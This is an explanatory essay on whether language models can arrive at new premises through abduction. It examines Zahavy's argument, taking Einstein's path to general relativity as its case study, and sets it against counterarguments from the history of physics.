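# Can language models reason their way to new premises? The "LLMs can't jump" position and the evidence for and against it

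## What the question is: three kinds of inference and two meanings of "jump"

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of writing to continue whatever text a user gives it. Researchers disagree about whether such a program can arrive at a new premise, meaning a starting assumption that neither the data nor the accepted theory supplies. The usual example is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Tom Zahavy (2026) argues that a model with the knowledge available to Einstein could not have invented that theory. The word "jump" comes from a letter in which Einstein drew discovery as a cycle. The thinker jumps from sense experience to axioms (the unproved statements at the base of a theory), deduces their consequences, and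 checks those against experience.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, name the lack of a testable definition as one main reason the debate remains open. A reader needs some idea of how these models learn before the definitions can be useful.

### How a language model learns

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model's output is a probability distribution over continuations. To write an answer, the model draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. When asked who first walked on the Moon, it produces "Neil Armstrong"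 because those words most often follow such a phrase in the training text.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts earn rewards. In mathematics and programming, software can hand out the reward. According to *DéjàQ* (2026), the software compares a mathematical answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the attempt scores 1 or 0. Training maximises the average of

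$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where *x* is the problem, *y* is the model's written attempt and *r* is the score. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, typically the one that entered this stage, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. In one popular version the model writes several attempts at the same problem, and training favours those that did better than the rest of the group.

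Most of such an attempt consists of intermediate steps. The steps a model writes before its final answer are called a chain of thought. Adding "let's think step by step" to a question often leads a model to write one, which raises accuracy on multi-step problems. Reinforcement learning goes further and strengthens whatever steps tend to lead to correct answers.

Floridi and colleagues argue that a language model only appears to reason, because it reproduces patterns of reasoning from the human texts it learned from. Their account describes the prediction stage of training. In the second stage, the model practises on problems, a checker tests its answers, and it learns from its own successes. It may have reached some of those by steps no human wrote down, so "it continues human text" is an incomplete description of a model trained this way.

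But the method needs a way to check answers. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in fields where no agreed answer exists. A new law of physics has the same problem, since there is no known answer to check it against. Even in mathematics the check can go wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a model that solves the problem but loses the reward because it wrote the answer in an unexpected format. Rewards also become rare when a model has never seen the relevant style of reasoning, as *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

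### Rule, Case and Result

Zahavy's argument rests on a classification by the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). Logicians before Peirce commonly divided arguments into necessary and probable ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he began dividing the probable ones into two kinds in about 1865. He took a simple argument, labelled its three statements Rule, Case and Result, and examined what happens when a reasoner infers each one from the other two.

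Floridi and colleagues' example of a wet lawn fits the scheme well. The Rule is that rain at night leaves the lawn wet in the morning, the Case is that it rained last night, and the Result is that the lawn is wet.

- **Deduction** goes from Rule and Case to Result. You know the rule and you heard the rain, so the lawn must be wet. If the premises are true, the conclusion cannot be false.
- **Induction** goes from Case and Result to Rule. After many rainy nights, each with a wet lawn the next morning, you conclude that rain at night always leaves the lawn wet. Some later morning may prove you wrong.
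- **Abduction** goes from Rule and Result to Case. You find the lawn wet, you know what rain does, and you infer that it rained. A neighbour's sprinkler would explain the same lawn.

Induction and abduction both draw conclusions that go beyond their premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), abduction relies on what would explain the facts, while induction relies only on how often things occur.

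Someone who infers from a wet lawn that it rained last night already has the Rule and supplies only a fact of a familiar kind, whereas Einstein supplied a new Rule. Zahavy's definition covers both, since it says that abduction infers a Case "(or a new Rule)" to explain a surprising Result. Most of the dispute is about inferring new Rules. A model that infers rain from a wet lawn has performed abduction in Peirce's first sense, but it has done nothing that resembles inventing general relativity.

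Peirce's later formula is broader. Someone notices a surprising fact; the fact would be unremarkable if some hypothesis A were true; so there is reason to suspect A. Here A can be anything, including a new law. But the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958, as Igor Douven recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, that A already appears in the second premise, so the thinker must have had the idea before the inference began. The formula explains why a hypothesis deserves attention, but not how anyone comes to think of it.

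In Peirce's mature view, abduction is the first step of inquiry. The inquirer makes a conjecture, deduces testable consequences from it, and tests them by experiment, a step Peirce now called induction. If the experiments go against the conjecture, the inquirer makes another. This cycle is close to Einstein's, and it shows where the jump occurs without describing its mechanism. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought that conceiving a theory neither called for logical analysis nor permitted it. So a critic who holds that language models lack the mechanism of abduction needs to get a description of that mechanism from somewhere other than Peirce's formula. Zahavy looks for it in physical imagination.

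### Crossing a category

A jump seems different from ordinary cleverness because it crosses from one kind of statement to another, or from one framework to another. "These two weights fell side by side" is an observation, while "Gravity and uniform acceleration are locally indistinguishable" is an axiom that covers every falling body, including those nobody will ever watch. Moving from the first to the second is a jump between kinds of statement. The move from Newton's gravity to general relativity is a jump between frameworks. Newton described gravity as a force between masses. In general relativity, a freely falling body follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime, so the curvature explains the motion that Newton attributed to a force.

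No series of deductive steps, however long, can lead from observations to a general law, because observations never entail one. At least one step has to go beyond its premises, but this doesn't establish how large that step must be. A gardener who extends a rule from nine wet mornings to the tenth also goes beyond the evidence, but only slightly.

Philosophers have not settled whether large conceptual changes break down into small ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* leaves open whether a real boundary separates picking a familiar hypothesis from creating a new one, or whether hypotheses just become gradually less familiar.

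In Zahavy's telling, Einstein began in 1907 with the thought that acceleration mimics gravity. By 1912 he had a theory in which gravity bends light and changes its speed. He then turned to the mathematics of curvature with Marcel Grossmann, published incorrect equations in 1913, and reached the right ones in November 1915. Viewed year by year, this looks like several moderate steps and one long detour. A defender of the leap can reply that the 1907 thought contained the real novelty and that the later work developed it.

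A language model's chain of thought can include guesses, tests of those guesses and retreats from bad ones, as well as deductions. Enough of these steps might lead to a premise that no single step would have reached. But the intermediate stages may look worse than the starting point, so small steps could suffice only if the system tolerates that. Zahavy notes that curved geometry makes the theory of gravity more complicated before it makes it simpler, so a system that required an improvement at every step might patch Newton's theory instead.

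### A second meaning of "jump"

In a separate discussion, "jump" means a discontinuous capability, an ability that goes from nearly absent to reliable between one generation of models and the next. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, reject the associated fear that advanced reasoning might emerge unpredictably and so pose an existential threat, which they treat as one of two extremes.

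Zahavy's claim is about a single inference, while the claim about sudden abilities is about a trend across many models, and neither implies the other. If successive models found a sound new axiom once in a thousand attempts, then once in a hundred, then once in ten, each success would be a leap to a new premise even though the ability grew gradually. If models went from always failing at long division to always getting it right within one generation, that would be a sudden gain in pure deduction, with no new premise. So a proof that models cannot invent axioms would not rule out sudden gains in programming, and a smooth curve of test scores is not evidence that models cannot leap to new premises.

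### Four tasks under one name

Even with the second meaning of "jump" set aside, people who argue about abduction in language models often have different tasks in mind. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) surveyed the research in *Wiring the 'Why'* and found no shared definition of abduction. Some researchers ask a model to rank explanations from a fixed set, others ask it to write an explanation from scratch, and both call the result abductive reasoning. Salimi and colleagues therefore separate generating hypotheses from selecting among them. The debate over Einstein involves two more tasks, for a total of four.

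| Task | What the solver receives | What the solver must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Evidence and a list of explanations | The best explanation on the list |
| Generating | Evidence and a vocabulary for describing it | An explanation in that vocabulary |
| Overriding | The same, plus a constraint that excludes the obvious answer | A different answer that meets the constraint |
| Inventing | Evidence that the existing vocabulary fits badly | New concepts, and an explanation that uses them |

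Choosing is what a doctor does when matching symptoms to known diseases. Language models do this well. Floridi and colleagues, who deny that the models truly reason, report near-human scores on tests where the model picks the option that best explains a short story. The task is limited because somebody else supplies the options, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen warned that the chosen explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot".

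The discovery of Neptune is an excellent example of generating. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and two astronomers, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier, independently proposed an unseen eighth planet. They came up with the hypothesis themselves, but planets, masses and orbits were all familiar ideas. Computers have done this kind of inference for decades. BACON, a program from around 1980, recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion by searching for regular relations in data. It was limited by how people set up the task, since they had to decide which data were relevant and what form of law to look for.

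The sequence 1, 2, 4 illustrates overriding. Most people continue it with 8. If they are told that the next number is odd, they have to give up doubling; 7 works if the steps grow by one each time. Shi and colleagues call the answer a model gives before it receives any such constraint its default completion, and their experiment tests what the model does when a constraint rules that answer out. They note that the experiment gives the model both the constraint and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein's case also raises the question of how a reasoner comes to propose these itself.

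That is the task of inventing, and Mercury shows how it differs from generating. Mercury's orbit also shifted in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers took the approach that had found Neptune and proposed a hidden planet near the Sun, which they named Vulcan. The hypothesis was sensible and used only Newton's concepts, but it was false. Einstein's equations gave the right shift in 1915 without an extra planet, but only after he had stopped describing gravity as a force.

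Zahavy's claim is about inventing, so high scores at choosing do not refute it. Poor scores at generating would make it more plausible but would not establish it. The tasks are not sharply separated, however. *"Theoric Transformations" and a New Classification of Abductive Inferences* (Hoffmann, 2010) distinguishes fifteen forms of abduction, partly by whether the reasoner infers a single fact, a type, a law, a theoretical model or a whole system of representation. It also separates ideas that are new to the thinker, as when a pupil works something out at school, from ideas that are new in history. A teacher can usually tell which kind a pupil's idea is, but this is much harder with a language model because the idea may have been in its training text.

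## The argument that language models cannot invent new premises

According to *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), Einstein sketched the process of discovery in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. The sketch starts with a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deductions and tests. Einstein held that no logical path could replace the jump.

Zahavy asks which of these steps a language model could perform. His preprint, dated 27 January 2026, names him as the only author, and the paper later entered the position track of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. It reports no experiment on a language model. Zahavy reasons from a single historical case, roughly as follows:

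1. Inventing general relativity required new axioms, above all the equivalence principle, which treats uniform acceleration and a uniform gravitational field as the same thing.
2. Induction could not have supplied these axioms, because the observations of the time fitted Newton's theory almost perfectly.
3. Deduction could not have supplied them, because axioms are where deduction starts.
4. Einstein therefore reached them by abduction, and he did so by simulating a bodily experience in his mind.
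5. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but they have no sensory experience with which to run such a simulation.
6. So language models cannot make the jump.

### The case against induction

In Newton's physics a body has two kinds of mass. Its inertial mass, $m_i$, measures how strongly it resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass, $m_g$, measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. In a gravitational field of strength $g$, the body accelerates at

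$$a = \frac{m_g}{m_i}\, g.$$

All bodies fall alike only if this ratio is the same for all of them. Newton's theory does not require that, but experimenters kept finding it to be true. Zahavy lists Newton's own pendulum tests, accurate to one part in a thousand, then Laplace's figure of one part in ten million and Eötvös's of one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy quotes the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that physicists had no real observational reason to want Einstein's theory when it appeared.

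A system that learns from its errors has little to work with here. Training measures a model's error, or loss, $L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, and moves those numbers a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ sets the direction of the step, and $\eta$ sets its size. A model that fitted Newton's laws to the data of 1907 would have had a loss near zero, so no gradient would have pushed it towards curved spacetime. The confirming evidence, such as Arthur Eddington's measurement of starlight bending near the Sun, came years after the theory.

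Zahavy's target is a theory that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber put forward in 2008. On this account, discovery is compression: the scientist looks for a shorter description of the observations, and the pleasure of discovery tracks how fast the description shrinks. A standard way to measure the length is

$$\ell(T) + \ell(D \mid T),$$

where $\ell(T)$ is the number of bits it takes to state the theory and $\ell(D \mid T)$ is the number it takes to record whatever the theory gets wrong or leaves open in the data. Newton's theory left very little open, so a better fit could save almost nothing.

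The theory itself could still get shorter. Einstein explained inertia and gravity with one idea where Newton had needed two, which is also compression, but the saving is tiny. If every substance had its own ratio of gravitational to inertial mass, a table of the ratios to nine decimal places would take about 30 bits per substance. Newtonian physics replaces the table with one line, "the ratio is always 1". The equivalence principle makes even that line unnecessary, since the equality now follows from the theory, but the mathematics of curved spacetime takes far more than one line to write down.

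Zahavy anticipates the reply and answers that the simplicity of general relativity is visible only in hindsight, because Einstein abandoned tensors and wrote incorrect equations before he reached it. That does not rule out a system that works out several unpromising theories in full and then compares their lengths.

The argument from missing error also applies less well to a language model than to a program that learns physics from measurements. A trained model asked for a new theory of gravity reads and writes text, rather than adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the error on planetary orbits. The physics literature of 1907 contained a serious problem that no table of orbits would have revealed.

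### The case against deduction

That year an editor asked Einstein for a review article on relativity. Most of physics fitted the 1905 theory with modest changes, but gravity didn't. The historian of science John Norton explains why in *Einstein for Everyone*. In Newton's theory the Sun pulls on the Earth instantly, which makes sense only if all observers agree on what is happening "now", and in special relativity they don't. Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski thought this was easy to fix. Gravity could travel at the speed of light, like electromagnetic effects, and there were many ways to write such a theory. Einstein found that in theories of this kind, a body moving sideways would fall slightly less far than a dropped one in the same time. The difference was much too small to measure. Other physicists knew about it and ignored it, but Einstein took it as a reason to look beyond special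 relativity.

Zahavy classes finding the contradiction between Maxwell's electromagnetism and Newton's physics as deduction. He grants that a language model could find it, much as it finds a bug in a program, but denies that finding the contradiction amounts to resolving it. He also classes as deduction the idea of writing a field theory of gravity patterned on Maxwell's equations. That stretches the word, because nothing in Maxwell's equations entails that gravity obeys similar ones. A physicist who proposes this is guessing by analogy. If a language model can make such guesses, it can already supply some premises that neither the data nor the old theory contains.

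His largest concession concerns the work that follows the axioms. Given the physical assumptions available to Einstein in 1915, he writes, a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity. He lists seven requirements that Einstein had collected by 1913. The equivalence principle is one. Others are that free bodies follow the straightest paths in spacetime, that the energy of a gravitational field is itself a source of gravity, and that the new theory must agree with Newton's when gravity is weak and motion is slow. The equations that finally emerged are

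$$R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_{ik} R = -\kappa\, T_{ik}.$$

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime and is built from the metric $g_{ik}$, which fixes distances and times. On the right, $T_{ik}$ describes the energy, momentum and stress of matter, and the constant $\kappa$ sets the strength of gravity.

Einstein needed more than two years to get from the requirements to these equations, partly because of a mistake that a machine might have caught. By early 1913 his collaborator Marcel Grossmann had identified the correct measure of curvature, the Riemann tensor, and had derived from it an expression close to the final one. The two men then wrongly concluded that this expression did not give Newton's law for weak, static fields, because they had made a false assumption about static fields. Einstein fell back on what Janssen and Renn call the "physical strategy", building equations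 by analogy with Maxwell's and making sure from the start that they conserved energy and momentum and reduced to Newton's theory. The result was the *Entwurf* ("sketch") theory of 1913, whose ten complicated equations had no clear geometrical meaning.

By the summer of 1915, Einstein knew that this theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not handle rotation. He then found a flaw in his proof that its equations were the only possible ones. *What Was Einstein's "Fateful Prejudice"?* (Norton, 2005) describes how Einstein devised a proposal in his notebook, dropped it, and revived it nearly three years later, when it led him to the final theory. In November 1915, while the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem, Einstein submitted a paper every week for four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth contained the equations above.

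Zahavy suggests that current systems could find such an error by testing subsets of the assumptions. Seven requirements have only 127 non-empty subsets, so a machine could drop them in every combination and work out what the rest allow. But the false assumption about static fields was not among the seven, and a search over subsets covers only assumptions that somebody has written down. Proof-checking software would help with unstated assumptions, because it rejects any step whose premises are missing.

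The Entwurf episode is a problem for Zahavy's argument, however. He presents the years from 1913 to 1915 as a mechanical search of the kind that machines do well, but he also writes that the 1913 derivation was logically sound and failed because its axioms were wrong. If a machine can find and replace a wrong axiom by search, it can do part of the work of choosing axioms. Norton also notes that the 1913 theory "flatly contradicted" the equivalence principle, so Einstein did not simply adopt that principle in 1907 and deduce the rest.

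Zahavy also argues that even a model that could deduce anything would have to decide that a problem such as gravity was worth working on. A theorem prover receives a statement to prove, but nobody had given Einstein one, and few physicists saw any need to replace Newton's theory.

### The elevator and manipulative abduction

Einstein later described the start of his theory as the happiest thought of his life: a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. The better-known thought experiment reverses this. A physicist wakes up in a closed box, often pictured as an elevator, far from any star or planet. Something pulls the box along with constant acceleration $a$. The physicist lets go of a lead ball and a wooden ball at height $h$ above the floor. No force now acts on either ball, so both keep the speed they had, while the floor gains on them and hits both after a time

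$$t = \sqrt{2h/a}.$$

Neither ball's mass appears in the formula. To the physicist, the two balls fall together, just as they would on Earth.

Einstein asserted that the field inside the accelerating box is a real gravitational field, not just an imitation of one. Norton points out that this is a strong claim because it covers all physical processes, not only falling bodies. A ray of light crossing the box follows a bent path as seen from inside, so gravity must bend light too.

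Zahavy divides the thought experiment into two stages, in which Einstein first imagined an observation and then explained it. Zahavy thinks ARC puzzles already test the second stage. The solver sees two to five pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. There are too few examples for statistics and no instructions to deduce from, so in his view the solver has to make an abductive leap. ARC puzzles do not include the imagined physical experience. For that part, he borrows the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term "manipulative abduction", which means reaching a hypothesis by acting on a real or imagined situation and seeing what happens. On Zahavy's account, Einstein noticed that the imagined feeling of acceleration matched the remembered feeling of gravity and inferred that the two were the same phenomenon.

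Some AI systems already do something that resembles Einstein's imagining. Zahavy mentions Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof and a chess program, which both improved by practising on invented variations of a problem. He argues that their variations stay inside fixed rules, while Einstein's led to a new rule.

The treatment of ARC means that Zahavy denies language models only one kind of abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* attributes an explicit version of this distinction to him. Ordinary abduction means choosing among known explanations, which Zahavy concedes language models can do. Manipulative abduction means inventing a cause for which language has no template yet. The January preprint does not make this concession. The conference listing, *Position*, keeps the preprint's abstract, which denies without qualification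 that models have the mechanism for abduction and calls them "structurally incapable" of the jump.

The two descriptions of manipulative abduction also differ in what could refute the claim. The preprint defines it by its method, thinking by doing, while the version that The Decoder reports defines it by its product, a cause that nobody has yet put into words. Suppose a language model proposed a sound new law of physics after reading a thousand papers. Under the second definition, the model would have done what Zahavy says it cannot do, but a defender using the first could accept the law and still deny that the model had jumped.

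To explain why language models lack this ability, Zahavy compares them to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Zahavy takes the comparison from a 1990 paper by Stevan Harnad on grounding, the link between a symbol and what it stands for in the world. On this view, a language model handles the word "fall" without any link to falling.

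The comparison to Searle's Chinese room does not support a claim about what models can produce. In Searle's story, the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and his point was that good answers don't prove understanding. A room that gave every answer Einstein would have given would also have given the equivalence principle. So Zahavy needs another reason to think that a lack of understanding would show in the output. The closest he comes to one is Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, which is evidence only about how Einstein worked.

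### World models as the proposed remedy

Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a system that predicts how an environment changes. He does not think video generators such as Google's Veo are enough. They show an unsupported apple falling because apples usually fall in the videos they learned from. Genie, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, also learns a set of actions, so a user or another program can intervene in the scene and watch the result. Zahavy argues that a machine must be able to cut the elevator's cable itself to repeat Einstein's thought experiment. He expects future versions, built on consistent physics instead of pixels alone, to serve as a "synthetic laboratory" for such experiments.

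Zahavy's proposal describes how to provide a machine with simulations, but not how the machine would turn them into new premises. A machine could run the elevator scene a million times and record that the balls always land together, but it would still have to get from that record to the statement that acceleration and gravity are equivalent. Zahavy identifies this "translation of simulation into formal axioms" as the critical bottleneck.

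There is also a limit to what a simulator could show. Light takes about ten billionths of a second to cross a box three metres wide. If the box accelerates as fast as a falling stone, the ray drops by about $5 \times 10^{-16}$ metres, which is less than the width of a proton. No one has felt or seen this, and a world model trained on ordinary video would show the ray going straight. Einstein reached the bending of light by insisting that the equivalence principle held for every process, not just falling balls. Physical sensation could not have supplied that step.

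### Whether the conclusion follows

If Einstein did find the equivalence principle by imagining what a falling body feels, his example shows that embodied simulation can lead to a new axiom, but not that it is the only way to reach one. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, accepts that a body can be sufficient for abduction but rejects what he calls the Embodiment Necessity Thesis, which holds that the reasoner must be in continuous bodily contact with the world. Zahavy's argument needs something close to that thesis, or at least the premise that a reasoner without senses has no other way to reach a new axiom, and a single successful case cannot establish either.

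The case study gives some reason to doubt the premise. Poincaré and Minkowski also had bodies and knew what falling was like, so access to physical sensation did not set Einstein apart. They knew of the conflict between gravity and relativity too, but were content with a simple repair. The facts Einstein started from had also been published. Physicists had long known that bodies fall alike, and according to Norton the weightlessness of a falling body was a commonplace of Newtonian gravity. The result of the elevator experiment follows from Newton's laws in a line of algebra, as the formula for $t$ shows. A defender can answer that the imagined sensation made Einstein take these familiar facts seriously. That may well be true, but then the sensation directed his attention, and other things could do that for a machine.

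Zahavy concludes that Einstein found general relativity by simulating a falling observer, not by searching over symbols. But Zahavy also describes Einstein's later work with Grossmann as a search over geometric constraints, which does not fit that conclusion. Norton also reports that Einstein relied mainly on physical intuition until 1912 and increasingly on mathematical simplicity afterwards.

Zahavy himself also loosens the requirement. Towards the end of the paper, he extends manipulative abduction to strong convictions that come before any formal theory, such as Kepler's Neoplatonic belief that the Sun belongs at the centre, or the anger behind Marx's analysis of capital. A person can get a Neoplatonic belief from books, so if such a conviction is enough to guide a jump, a system that learned from books is not obviously excluded.

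The argument is also harder to apply to mathematics. Zahavy says that his proposal is tailored to the physical sciences, yet he calls the need for the jump universal. He suggests that in mathematics the simulation would take place in "the abstract landscape of formal systems", but he does not develop the idea. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) starts from this gap and argues that mathematicians create concepts in several ways, so skill at one may not carry over to another. Alan Turing, for instance, arrived at his abstract computing machine by formalising what a human clerk does when following a rulebook. A language model can act on formal systems directly, by writing a definition, running a proof checker and examining what follows. This is the only kind of thinking by doing that applies to mathematics,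 so the argument from missing senses gives no reason to expect a limit there.

The phrase "structurally incapable" is a separate difficulty. Because a language model draws each token from a probability distribution, the probability that it writes a particular sentence of $n$ tokens after a prompt $x$ is the product

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which may be extremely small but is not zero, unless the operator has set the program to discard unlikely tokens. The equivalence principle is a sentence, so the structure of a language model does not prevent it from writing one like it. Random typing could produce the same sentence, of course, and nobody would call that a discovery. But this turns the claim into one about odds, namely how often a model proposes a good new axiom and how reliably it can tell that axiom from the bad ones. Zahavy estimates neither,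 and the history of one physicist contains no information about either. In his closing section he gives a more modest answer, that "current" language models could not have invented general relativity, which a better model could overturn without any change in structure.

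## Does the leap need a body? Cases from the history of physics

No number of cases like Einstein's can show that reaching a new axiom requires bodily imagination, because a single physicist who reached one without imagining any bodily experience would be a counterexample.

Every physicist in history had a body, though, so a historical case can show at most that bodily imagination played no part in a particular step. It can't show that a reasoner who had never seen or touched anything would have managed the same step. Farmer distinguishes the claim that a reasoner needs a body while making the inference from the claim that the skill depends on representations which people with bodies built up over time. He disputes only the first, and points out that language models already learn from what embodied people wrote and drew. A third version, which may be nearest to Zahavy's view, is that the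 reasoner must have past sensory experience of its own to replay, and evidence against this would have to come from a machine.

Zahavy's argument also depends on the history being accurate. He says he offers no new history and relies on established sources, chiefly Norton's online account. Some parts of that history look different in light of Norton's research papers and Einstein's letters.

### Michelson, Morley and the magnet

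Zahavy presents Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity as the answer to the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. But Norton (2004), in *Einstein’s Investigations of Galilean Covariant Electrodynamics Prior to 1905*, finds that the experiment "played no memorable role" in Einstein's thinking. In a 1952 note, Einstein wrote that it had influenced him only indirectly. He gave more weight to Fizeau's measurement of the speed of light in moving water and to stellar aberration, the small shift in the apparent positions of stars caused by the Earth's motion.

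Zahavy also writes that the experiment found exactly Einstein's second postulate, that light has the same speed for every observer in steady motion. Norton points out that the result is equally compatible with an emission theory, in which light leaves its source at a fixed speed relative to that source, as a bullet leaves a gun. The lamp and detector both moved with the Earth, so an emission theory predicts the same null result. Einstein considered such a theory for a time.

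What mattered most to him was a puzzle about a magnet and a wire. If you push a magnet past a loop of wire, a current flows. If you push the loop past the magnet at the same relative speed, the same current flows. The physics of the day explained the two cases differently: a moving loop carries its charges through a magnetic field, which pushes on them directly, while a moving magnet creates an electric field that drives the charges. Einstein later called the idea that these were two different cases "unbearable". He concluded that whether an electric field exists depends on the observer's motion. Where one observer finds only a magnetic field $\mathbf{H}'$, an observer moving through it at velocity $\mathbf{v}$ also finds an electric field

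$$\mathbf{E} = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbf{v} \times \mathbf{H}'.$$

This case tests the need for a body better than the elevator does. The principle that electromagnetism obeys the relativity of motion was a new premise, and Einstein reached it because a theory gave two explanations for one measurable result. The explanations differed over the field inside a wire, which no one can feel. A defender of bodily simulation can point to another thought experiment, in which Einstein, at sixteen, imagined chasing a beam of light. Norton argues that this aroused a "visceral suspicion" of the ether but gave no sound reason to reject it, and that its real use came later, as an argument against emission theories. Almost no documents survive from those years, so we can't settle how much either thought experiment contributed.

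Special relativity also had plenty of data behind it. Weinstein's *From Drag to Invariance* (2025) traces the pressure that a series of awkward experiments put on Einstein between 1895 and 1905. Norton (2020) argues in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* that the theory was already encoded in the nineteenth century's results on electricity and magnetism. He considers general relativity quite different, because observation gave Einstein little guidance beyond the old fact that all bodies fall alike. So Norton, the historian whom Zahavy follows, supports Zahavy's point about the scarcity of data.

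### Mercury as an error signal

Zahavy goes further and says that Einstein had no error signal. He mentions the drift in Mercury's orbit but writes that it "was not considered important enough". Einstein did consider it important, because on 24 December 1907 he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he was working on a relativistic law of gravitation and hoped it would explain Mercury's motion (Einstein, 1907). In October and November he had been busy with the review article that contains the equivalence principle, and he had finished it before he wrote the letter. So the letter does not show that Mercury gave him the idea, but it shows that he had a measured value to match almost from the start.

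He also used that number. According to *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript*, an editorial note in Einstein's collected papers, he and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion soon after Einstein and Grossmann finished the draft theory of 1913. *Mercury's perihelion* (2021) gives their result as 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century that needed explaining, but Einstein kept the theory for two more years.

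A weaker form of Zahavy's premise holds. A single number can count against a theory, but it gives very little guidance on what should replace it. Either a hidden planet or a tiny change to Newton's inverse-square law would have accounted for Mercury's drift, and nothing in the 43 arcseconds pointed to curved spacetime. However, the number would have been very useful to a machine that proposes many theories and tests each one, since it distinguishes the 1913 draft from the 1915 theory.

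### One leap or many steps

In Einstein's own telling, the equivalence principle was the foundation of everything that followed, but in 1907 he introduced it more modestly, as an "assumption" with heuristic value. Norton explains that in the simple relativistic theories of gravity Einstein had rejected, an object's sideways motion changed how fast it fell. The accelerating box gave him one example of a gravitational field without that defect, and he planned to study it and generalise from it.

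In his theory of 1912, the speed of light $c$ acts as the gravitational potential. Inside the accelerating box, $c$ increases steadily with height $x$:

$$c = c_0 + ax.$$

Einstein's first field equation allowed this, because for a field of this kind in empty space it required only that $d^2c/dx^2 = 0$. Then he discovered that the theory violated the conservation of momentum. His repair changed the requirement to

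$$\frac{d^2\sqrt{c}}{dx^2} = 0,$$

so that the square root of $c$, rather than $c$ itself, had to increase steadily. The accelerating box no longer satisfied the equation. Einstein wrote that he took this step "with difficulty", since the equivalence principle could now hold only for infinitely small fields.

The next year Einstein turned the repair into a method by requiring energy and momentum to be conserved and working backwards to equations that guaranteed it. The method produced the draft theory of 1913, in which uniform acceleration generated no gravitational field. He mentioned the equivalence principle only vaguely in those years and restored it to its earlier role after November 1915. Textbooks still use the conservation method as the fastest way to the final equations, because $R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2} g_{ik}R$ is the combination of the simplest curvature terms that conserves energy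 and momentum automatically.

Another step led Einstein towards curved geometry. As Norton describes it, he considered a rapidly spinning disk covered with small rulers. Special relativity shortens rulers along their direction of motion, so those around the rim shrink and those across the diameter do not. More rulers then fit around the rim than $\pi$ times the number across, which contradicts Euclid's geometry. Einstein could deduce this from a theory he already had, and the deduction doesn't depend on what riding on the disk would feel like.

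All this looks more like a search with revisions than a single leap. Einstein demoted his most famous axiom when it clashed with an ordinary conservation law, and that law did much to determine the equations. Defenders of the leap still have a good reply, also from Norton. Only the equivalence principle gave Einstein the clue that the spacetime of special relativity already contains gravity as a special case. A theory of gravity should therefore generalise that spacetime instead of adding a gravitational field to it. Einstein wrote in 1950 that without this way of thinking, no reasonable person would have connected curvature with gravity.

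### Feynman's route

But physicists later reached the same equations by adding a field to the spacetime of special relativity. Yong Zheng-Xin raised this in an August 2026 blog reply to Zahavy, which *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises. The physicist Richard Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, in which particles carry forces, and asked what kind of particle could carry gravity. His derivation, outlined below, is largely deductive.

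1. Gravity acts over unlimited distances, so its particle has no mass.
2. Particles of spin 1, like the photon, make like charges repel, but masses attract each other. Spin 0 gives attraction, but a spin-0 field would not bend light. The next candidate is spin 2.
3. The source of a massless spin-2 field has to be energy and momentum, and the field must act on every kind of energy with the same strength.
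4. The field itself carries energy, so it is also one of its own sources. Including that energy changes the field, which changes its energy, and so on. The corrections add up to Einstein's equations.

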